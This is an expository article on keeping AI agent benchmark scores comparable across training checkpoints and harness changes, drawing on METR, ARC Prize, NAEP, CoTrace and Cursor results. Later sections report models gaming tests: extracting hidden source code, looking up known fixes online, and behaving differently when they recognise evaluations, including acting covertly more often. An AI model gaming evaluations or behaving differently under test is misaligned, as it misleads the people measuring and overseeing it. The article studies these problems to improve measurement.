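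The hard part is deciding whether a change affects comparisons between checkpoints. Renaming a log file doesn't, but tidying up the harness may accidentally change a prompt. A team can check this without running the model again by replaying stored trajectories. Given the recorded model replies and tool results, the new harness should build exactly the same prompts and issue the same commands as before. A new grader should give the same result as the old one for every stored patch. If anything differs, it is safest to assume the change needs a new version.

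A team that saves several changes for one new version has to link its series less often. But it then learns only the combined effect of the changes, which is often enough for a trend line.

### Re-testing a reference checkpoint

Matching manifests show only that nothing listed in them changed. To detect other changes, a team can regularly re-test a reference checkpoint, an old set of weights that it never updates. If the score moves by more than noise can explain, the setup must have changed.

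Re-testing the reference checkpoint with more runs can detect smaller changes. In the earlier example of a 500-task test with a standard error of 1.4 points per run, if the team ran the reference checkpoint eight times at the start of the series, one new run can reliably detect a shift of about 4.2 points, and four new runs can detect 2.4 points. One new run should therefore detect a wrong chat template that ruins many attempts, but it would probably miss an effect like the 1.5 points Anthropic measured from extra memory on SWE-bench.

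Plotting the re-test scores on their own chart makes slow drift easier to see. By averaging five single re-tests, the team can reliably detect a shift of 2.3 points, but by then it may have added five doubtful checkpoints to the main line.

Small benchmarks are much less sensitive. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran one frozen harness ten times on the same 20 games with the same model. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points on a scale where the best harnesses reach 100. With those ten runs as a baseline, one more run could reliably detect only a shift of about 12 points or more.

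Error counts can reveal a problem before the score does. In Anthropic's memory experiment, a looser limit cut infrastructure errors with no clear change in the score. At those rates, a test with 500 attempts would have about 10 errors instead of about 29, a difference a team would notice in one run.

A reference checkpoint can detect only changes that affect its own attempts. An early checkpoint that gives up after 20 steps will never reach a time limit, so its score won't change if the servers slow down and the longer attempts of later checkpoints start to hit that limit. It therefore makes sense to keep two reference checkpoints, one early and one recent, and to replace the recent one occasionally, after running it and its replacement in the same week.

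Some re-tests will look wrong by chance, so the team should first repeat any that gives a surprising score. If the shift remains, the team can restore old components one at a time until the reference score returns. The old setup was probably still intact at the last normal re-test, so the team has to discard all scores recorded after that and run those checkpoints again.

### Upgrading the setup step by step

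A planned upgrade is easier to handle because the team can measure its effect before relying on the new scores. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Keep the old weights, with at least one checkpoint from each stage of training, along with everything needed to run the old setup.
2. Run a reference checkpoint in the old setup and confirm that it still gets its old score. Otherwise the setup has already drifted, and the upgrade will take the blame.
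3. Finish the new setup on separate practice tasks, then freeze it and write its manifest.
4. Choose several checkpoints for bridge runs, including early and late ones and any that behave differently, for example because they make longer attempts.
5. Run each of them in both setups during the same days and on the same machines, alternating between the two.
6. Compare the results task by task for each checkpoint, then check whether the new setup helped some checkpoints more than others.
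7. Decide whether to keep the upgrade and what to do with the old scores.

Step 2 follows NVIDIA's advice for adding an outside benchmark to its toolkit, which is to reproduce the published numbers with the original software and then run the same models in the toolkit. If the numbers match in the original software but not in the toolkit, the move caused the problem.

Practice tasks matter in step 3 because people improve a harness by looking at its failures. In experiments by Lehmann and Vahdati, models built their own harnesses and revised them twice using feedback from five games. Across 27 attempts, the score rose by an average of 8.42 points on those five games and 2.80 points on 20 games that the models had received no feedback from. The 95% interval for the 2.80-point gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit on new games could be zero. A team that debugs its new harness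 on the benchmark will probably overestimate the improvement in the same way.

The alternation in step 5 protects the comparison from changes in the machines over time. If the team runs v1 in March and v2 in April, a busier cluster in April will look like a fault in v2. If both run during the same period, a busy cluster affects both.

Step 6 usually takes the most runs. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the comparison between original and revised harnesses for three of their 27 cases, which they had chosen in advance. The repeats confirmed one large gain (30.82 points, with an interval of 9.97 to 51.67) and one large loss (16.57 points, with an interval of 4.99 to 28.16). The repeats left it unclear whether the third harness had changed at all.

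Testing whether the upgrade helps two checkpoints equally is even harder, because it involves four scores. In the 500-task example, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two upgrade effects takes about 16 runs of each checkpoint in each setup, or 32,000 attempts in total. Most teams will run fewer than that. If they find no significant difference, the true difference is probably not huge, but one correction may still not fit every checkpoint.

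Looking at tasks separately can expose effects that cancel out in the overall score. The revisions that Lehmann and Vahdati studied improved the average score on 13 of the 20 games and lowered it on seven, by as much as 15 points.

### Re-running, linking or showing a break

Lehmann and Vahdati advise comparing each revision with a preserved baseline and rolling it back if it isn't good enough to replace the baseline. Twelve of their 27 final harnesses scored lower than the originals on the held-out games. Picking whichever version scored best on the five feedback games would have cut that number to five and raised the average gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points. They came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fair test.

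If the team keeps the upgrade and has all its old weights, re-running the whole series in the new setup is usually the best choice. It can also take fewer attempts than carefully linking the two setups. Running 21 checkpoints once on 500 tasks takes 10,500 attempts, while running three bridge checkpoints eight times in both setups takes 24,000. If only the grader or the analysis changed, rescoring the stored results may be enough.

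Linking is useful when some of the old weights are gone or the series is very long. The team uses the bridge runs to estimate what the missing checkpoints would have scored in the new setup. This adds error to every old score. Suppose a score has a standard error of 1.4 points and the correction comes from one run of a bridge checkpoint in each setup, so it has a standard error of 2.0. The corrected score then has a standard error of

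$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

With eight runs in each setup, this falls to 1.6 points. The error in the correction shifts all the old scores up or down together, so a smooth line doesn't show that the link is accurate. The formula also assumes that the upgrade has the same effect on every checkpoint.

If the effect varies a lot, or if the new setup can't run the old checkpoints, the team should stop the old line and start a new one with a visible gap. Readers then can't compare scores across the gap, but they also won't mistake the effect of a setup upgrade for progress in the model.

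### What one bridge checkpoint gets wrong

In the invented example from the start, v2 of the harness raises checkpoint 1's score by 6 points, checkpoint 2's by 8 and checkpoint 3's by 10. Suppose the team tests checkpoint 1 in both versions, finds the 6-point difference and adds it to both old scores.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Gain from 2 to 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores as tested | 40 | 42 | 51 | 9 |
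| Old scores plus 6 | 46 | 48 | 51 | 3 |
| Scores if all three had used v2 | 46 | 50 | 51 | 1 |

The correction removes most of the false jump but still leaves a gain of 3 points, when the real gain under v2 is 1. The 3-point gain may be more likely to mislead readers than the original 9, because it looks plausible and the chart is labeled as corrected for the harness.

Bridge runs at checkpoints 1 and 3 would give differences of 6 and 10, enough to show that a single correction won't work. The midpoint, 8, is right for checkpoint 2 here because the effect grows evenly. In a real training run, the effect could jump when the model first learns to use a new tool, and the midpoint would then be wrong. A third bridge run in the middle can check for this.

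### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR made a similar upgrade to the test it uses to measure the time horizons of released models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026, METR replaced the original test, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software that runs them.

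METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the description, the estimated human time or both for another 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also switched its software from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

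METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, needed large changes to the harness or had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them, and had to use Vivaria for both. A team training its own model can avoid losing access to earlier checkpoints by keeping their weights.

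These are some of the horizons before and after the change, in minutes:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single correction converts the first column into the second. If METR had used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its only bridge, it would have raised every old estimate by 7% and given the later GPT-4 a horizon of about 9 minutes instead of 3.6.

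Time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days in version 1.0 to 131 days in version 1.1, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2023 is 21% shorter, which means the growth rate is about 26% higher, although METR describes progress over that period as about 20% more rapid.

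Some of that difference could come from fitting the trend to fewer models. Comparing the same two models in both versions gives a rough check. From GPT-4 (0314) to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in version 1.0 and 6.5 times in version 1.1, which shortens the doubling time by about 12%. The tests themselves therefore seem to account for part of the change, although two models are too few to determine exactly how much.

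For the same pair, combining the old estimate for GPT-4 with the new one for Opus 4.5 gives 5.9 doublings, compared with 6.5 when both estimates come from version 1.1. Mixing setups exaggerated progress in the invented example, but here it hides some of the progress that version 1.1 shows. METR's trend since 2019 has this problem on a small scale. Its doubling time is 196 days in both versions, but the version 1.1 trend still uses version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the new tasks had lowered those estimates too, the long-run trend would also have become steeper.

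### Tasks or infrastructure

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, with a relatively small share from the move to Inspect. It tested this by running five models on the old tasks in both systems and three of those five on the new tasks in both. For those three models, the results form a complete two-by-two grid, again in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
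|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the tasks first raises the horizon by 23%, and then changing the software raises it by another 3%. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, and then changing the tasks raises it by 53%. The horizon ends at 119 minutes either way, and the tasks have the larger effect in both orders, so the o3 results support METR's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed in any comparison.

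The result for GPT-4o is less clear. Its horizon fell by about a third when METR kept the old tasks and changed only the software, and by about the same amount when METR stayed in Vivaria and changed only the tasks. The software may therefore have mattered as much as the tasks for this model, although METR rounded the results on the new tasks to whole minutes, which makes a big difference when the numbers are this small.

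METR also compared Vivaria and Inspect on individual tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR concludes that these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness or its prompts. The other three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed no significant difference, although Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 34% longer in Inspect. A large change in a horizon can therefore be noise, and comparing paired task scores gives better evidence about the software than comparing two horizons.

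The published confidence intervals are a poor test for drift. METR notes that the new horizons generally lie within the old intervals, but those intervals include the variation expected from drawing a completely different set of tasks. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely than the intervals suggest, and a real effect of the software could easily fit inside the intervals.

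The five models that METR ran in both systems don't include the ones whose results changed most. GPT-5's result rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Another GPT-4 version's result fell by 35%, but it was one of the two models that METR ran only in Vivaria, so the move to Inspect can't have caused that drop.

METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and accepts that it now measures a slightly different quantity. That seems reasonable, but it means neither 165 nor 131 days is simply the correct doubling time. A team that expects to add tasks can reduce this problem by writing the selection rule into its first manifest.

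### A correction that needed no new runs

Two months later, METR changed the trend again without touching a model, a task or a harness. METR (2026) found a mistake in the code that turns task results into time horizons. The code fits a curve for the probability that a model completes a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. METR meant to choose the values that best fit the results. If $L(h,\beta)$ measures the fit, the code was instead maximizing

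$$C \cdot L(h,\beta) - \beta^2,$$

with $C$ set to 10. Subtracting $\beta^2$ penalizes steep curves, so the fitted curves were all a little too shallow. On March 3, METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

This mistake made strong models look better and weak ones look worse, which made the trend look steeper. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, and the fitted curve passes through that point. With a steepness of 0.8, the curve falls to 50% at 11.3 hours, but with a shallower steepness of 0.75, it falls to 50% at 12.7 hours. For a weak model that completes 20% of two-hour tasks, the 50% point is below two hours, and the same flattening moves it from 21 minutes to 19.

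The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR had saved the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate every model's horizon with the same code. If it had corrected only the models it tested after March, the line would have dropped for a reason unrelated to AI progress. The doubling times of 165 and 131 days predate the correction, so they shouldn't go on the same chart as horizons published after it.

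The post that explains the correction also shows that the analysis can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because removing a few surprising failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no evidence of cheating and suspects that this drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

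METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers both versions under separate labels and lists the March correction in a dated log. The data and analysis code are also public, so someone who finds an old chart can work out which version it used. This is much harder with a dashboard that overwrites old results without notice.

### The reading test that changed in 1986

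School testing had the same problem decades earlier. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969 to track what they know over time. Its 1986 reading test showed large drops from 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18 years, and that it delayed publication by at least four months.

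The staff who investigated ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the possibility that changes to the test had caused the decline. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) concluded that the existing data weren't enough to estimate the effect of those changes. In 1986 NAEP had tested some groups of students, called bridge samples, under conditions close to the earlier ones, but the results hadn't settled the question.

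An expert panel also blamed the changes in the test. Most members thought the changes might have hurt weaker students in particular and so lowered the average, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). A harness change can likewise affect some checkpoints more than others. One panel member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed and argued that the decline was real.

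NAEP needed new data to find out, so it tested students again in its next assessment, in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. According to the summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), reading declined slightly at all ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They still didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend.

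NAEP used the same questions in both years, so freezing the task list alone wouldn't have kept its results comparable. For an agent, the context includes the harness, the prompt and the machines, so a manifest has to cover much more than the tasks.

After 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) split into two programs. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* explains that the main test could change with school curricula, while a separate long-term test kept the same booklets and procedures. A training team can similarly run a small frozen suite at every checkpoint and an up-to-date suite at only some.

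Kolen also describes test equating, which other testing programs use to keep scores comparable when they replace questions. One method assigns students at random to the old or the new version. The two groups should be equally able on average, so if the group with the old version averages 60 and the group with the new version averages 55, the new version is probably about 5 points harder. The other method puts some of the old questions into the new test. These shared questions have to represent the whole test and appear in the same context each time.

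Students have to be split into random groups because taking one version may help them with the other. Testing doesn't change a checkpoint, so a team can run the same one on both versions as often as it likes. The team can also go back to older checkpoints, since one saved in March is unchanged in October. NAEP couldn't do this in 1988, because the nine-year-olds it had tested in 1984 were four years older.

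If an old checkpoint's weights are gone, tasks shared by the old and new versions of a test can still help compare it with later checkpoints. METR left 102 tasks unchanged between its two versions, and the old results on those tasks remain comparable if the software had little effect. But these tasks probably don't represent the new test well, because version 1.1 has more than twice as many long tasks as the old version. Kolen limits equating to versions built to the same specification. Linking tests with different content requires stronger assumptions, so Kolen recommends further study of a design in which the old and new tests overlap whenever the test changes. With that overlap, the old series is still running if a link turns out to be wrong.

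Even shared questions can change in difficulty. A science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988 became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science. NCES's *Treating Items as Different Across Assessment Years* explains that when a question works very differently in two years, NAEP ordinarily treats it as two separate questions. If a task's solution has appeared online, a team can likewise keep the task's old results but stop using it to link old scores to new ones.

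## What a frozen setup still gets wrong

NAEP's acid rain question became easier even though its wording stayed the same, because the students had changed. Training changes a model much faster than a student population changes. A later checkpoint may no longer suit the harness, or may have learned shortcuts that earlier ones never tried, and the score then stops measuring what it measured at the start of the series. Checking the manifest or rerunning a reference checkpoint won't detect this, because the setup is the same and the old weights still get their old score.

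### When the harness holds newer models back

In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games with unexplained rules. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning setting:

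| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column mean little. But the harness clearly affects whether extra reasoning seems to help. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the other harness.

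In July, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's official harness was holding its models back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is reasonable, because it trains its models with their reasoning retained and they learn to rely on it.

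Mixing the two harnesses makes progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain within the Standard harness is 55.

A specialized harness doesn't always help, though. In February 2026, METR checked whether its general-purpose harnesses were making models look weaker than they are. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, harnesses that the models' developers have optimized for their own models. It compared these with its earlier results for Opus in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them. To see whether chance could explain the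 differences, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the harnesses are equally good. Time horizon estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and METR describes its versions of Claude Code and Codex as unpolished. Both products are also meant mainly for interactive work, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR did check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the token budget barely changed the time horizon.

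The ARC-AGI-3 and METR results are consistent if the main danger is a harness that withholds something the model needs. The differences METR lists are mostly longer prompts, a better file editor and helper agents. In ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness withholds the model's earlier reasoning, although the model has to learn over many moves. A team choosing a harness to freeze should probably worry more about anything the harness deletes than about missing features.

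The help a harness provides can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up tasks too early when its context was nearly full. According to another Anthropic post, summarizing the history hadn't been enough to fix this, so the engineers made the harness start a fresh context with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the fault, so the resets no longer served a purpose.

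Suppose resets like these raise an early checkpoint's score from 40% to 50% and do nothing for a later one, which scores 52% with or without them. The gain from training is 12 points when measured without resets, but only 2 points on a harness frozen with them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats removing such parts as routine as models improve. That makes sense for a product, but in a frozen series it would make scores from before and after the removal no longer comparable.

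### Checkpoints tested in their own harnesses

*CoTrace* (2026) compares checkpoints of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of models from different generations. Its method alternates between improving the harness and training the model. The researchers ran it once with fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the original model and both trained versions on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Each of the three ran first in mini-SWE-agent and then in the harness developed for it.

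| | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Attempts without a patch | Solved in own harness | Attempts without a patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 34.7% | 108 | 37.3% | 59 |
| Fine-tuned | 24.7% | 155 | 35.0% | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 36.7% | 84 | 41.0% | 36 |

The researchers tested the differences by counting the tasks that only one of two checkpoints solved. The p-value is the probability that these tasks would split at least this unevenly between the two checkpoints if they were equally good.

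| Comparison | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RL and original, mini-SWE-agent | 33 | 27 | 0.52 |
| RL and original, own harnesses | 31 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and original, own harnesses | 17 | 24 | 0.35 |
| RL and fine-tuned, own harnesses | 36 | 18 | 0.02 |

Reinforcement learning didn't produce a clear gain over the original model in either arrangement. Its lead grew from 2.0 points to 3.7 when each checkpoint had its own harness, but chance could explain both leads. Only the comparison between the two trained checkpoints had a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for three comparisons would raise it to about 0.06.

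The shared harness, mini-SWE-agent, mattered most for the fine-tuned checkpoint, which trailed the original by 10 points there but by only 2.3 in its own harness. More than half of the fine-tuned checkpoint's attempts in mini-SWE-agent ended without a patch. Among attempts that reached the grader, the original, fine-tuned and RL checkpoints succeeded at similar rates (54.2%, 51.0% and 50.9%), so most of the 10-point drop probably came from trouble with an unfamiliar harness rather than from worse repairs. Reinforcement learning had used a format much like mini-SWE-agent's, with one command per turn, which may be why only 15 of the RL checkpoint's attempts failed over formatting, compared with 57 for the fine-tuned one.

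A team that had frozen mini-SWE-agent as its harness would probably have discarded the fine-tuned checkpoint. That would be the right choice for a customer who uses mini-SWE-agent. Otherwise, the result makes the fine-tuning look more harmful than it was, although the checkpoint didn't beat the original even in its own harness.

The own-harness scores can't isolate the effect of training either, because the harness changes along with the weights. *CoTrace* reports all four pairings of two models and two harnesses, on the 102 command-line tasks it used to decide which updates to keep. The original model solved 78 tasks in the old harness and 82 in the new one, and a fine-tuned checkpoint solved 82 and 86. Training added four tasks in either harness, so freezing the old one would not have changed the measured gain. Single runs vary by about two tasks, so the exact match is partly luck.

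The trained models showed little or no gain on a new benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, when run in the baseline harness. The original and fine-tuned models solved an average of 18.7 and 18.3 of the 89 tasks, and the RL checkpoint solved about one more. On the 102-task set, the two trained models had gained 10 and 12 tasks when run in their own harnesses, which accounted for 4 and 5 of those tasks. The weights' share of the gain may have been lost on Terminal-Bench 2.1 because of the baseline harness, the new tasks or both.

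### When later checkpoints exploit the test more

A model that learns to find shortcuts can score higher on a frozen test without getting better at the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

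The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the resulting 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The same attempts could therefore put Sol slightly behind or far ahead of other leading models on a chart, depending on how the cheating is counted.

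METR doesn't consider the result under any of the three rules a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may penalize a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

Even if a team scores cheating by the same rule throughout a training run, the measured gain depends on that rule when cheating becomes more common. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and never cheats. A later one solves 45 honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 30. Its score is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 64% if the team leaves those attempts out and 75% if they count as successes. The measured gain is therefore 5, 24 or 35 points.

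Blocking the shortcuts and rerunning the test gives better evidence. Cursor did this for SWE-bench Pro and for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* first describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most often, the agent had found the human programmer's change on the public web.

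Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts, and blocks network access except to approved package registries. These are the results for three models:

| | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, strict | Drop on Multilingual | Drop on Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points | under 1 point |
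| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but 6.0 points higher in the strict harness. About 60% of the apparent progress disappeared, even though both models were always given the same test. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, went from nearly 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness to more than 4 points behind in the strict one.

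The drops aren't exact measures of cheating, because blocking the web also prevents an agent from reading documentation. They also depend on the prompt. The models tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Still, Cursor had little commercial reason to exaggerate a problem that affected its own model more than any other on SWE-bench Pro. More capable models don't always show larger drops. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the drop was between 1.1 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

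Cursor's results also show that counting every shortcut as a failure can greatly understate a model's ability. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness. Removing the 63% of successes that the auditor flagged would leave about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% with the shortcuts blocked. If the auditor was roughly right, Opus 4.8 had looked up many fixes that it could have worked out itself. A training team can run the same check on an early and a late checkpoint. If the late one's score drops much more with shortcuts blocked, the frozen setup's scores have exaggerated progress.

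### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model that had gone through reinforcement learning showed in its written reasoning that it knew about the evaluation 20.6% of the time. The rate rose during training meant to improve the model's abilities, which Hobbhahn thinks probably caused the increase. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, he believes test recognition came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developer intends.

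Ai2's open checkpoints show a similar trend. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter models that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The model trained for longer mentioned being tested about twice as often. The analysis covers five safety benchmarks and may not apply to leading commercial models, whose training is quite different.

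A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the test measures how the model chooses to behave. When Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning to remove its awareness of the test, it acted covertly more often, and adding such awareness made it do so less often. If misbehavior on a frozen safety test falls at each checkpoint, the model may be improving or getting better at spotting the test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

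An agent that recognizes a test of ability could score higher for good or bad reasons. If GPT-5 had realized that nobody would answer it in Codex, it might have kept working. In one of Cursor's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 but found that the installed program already worked, because the container was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that a solution existed and went looking for it.

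Counting explicit mentions of a test misses cases where a model recognizes the test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to six open models. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore held some information about whether a prompt was a test, but the models may not have used it.

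Researchers at OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning had sometimes become too elaborate for them to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. A model can also recognize a test correctly but guess wrongly what the test rewards. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* studies this with an artificial task in which hints about the reward conflict with direct instructions. Later checkpoints favored the hints more strongly. A team can record how often each checkpoint explicitly mentions being tested alongside its score, but a low rate doesn't prove that the model is unaware.

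### Leaked tasks and scores near the ceiling

Test material can enter the training data between two checkpoints, for example when a new stage of training adds recent web pages that discuss the tasks. The later checkpoint may then reproduce a memorized answer where the earlier one had to solve the task. Keeping tasks private reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of possible leakage from the 120 "semi-private" tasks in ARC-AGI-2, because testing commercial models means sending the tasks to the companies that run them.

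ARC Prize requires those companies not to keep the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chances to learn the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The gap also narrows when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, so for the strongest models a narrower gap is weak evidence of a leak.

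A team that stores test trajectories beside its training data may include them in the next training stage by mistake. *CoTrace* stops a run if the identifier of any task from its 102-task set appears in the training data. This catches exact copies but would miss a rewritten version of the same task. The researchers don't call those 102 tasks a test set, because they used them to decide which updates to keep. A long frozen series has the same weakness, because each time a team keeps or discards a change based on the score, it fits the training run a little more closely to those tasks, even if the model never trains on them.

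A test can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the ceiling on three benchmarks, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. The ceiling may be below 100% if a benchmark contains broken tasks. On *CoTrace*'s 102-task set, a larger Qwen model solved 97 tasks before the paper's training, so it could gain at most five, which isn't much more than the usual difference between two runs.

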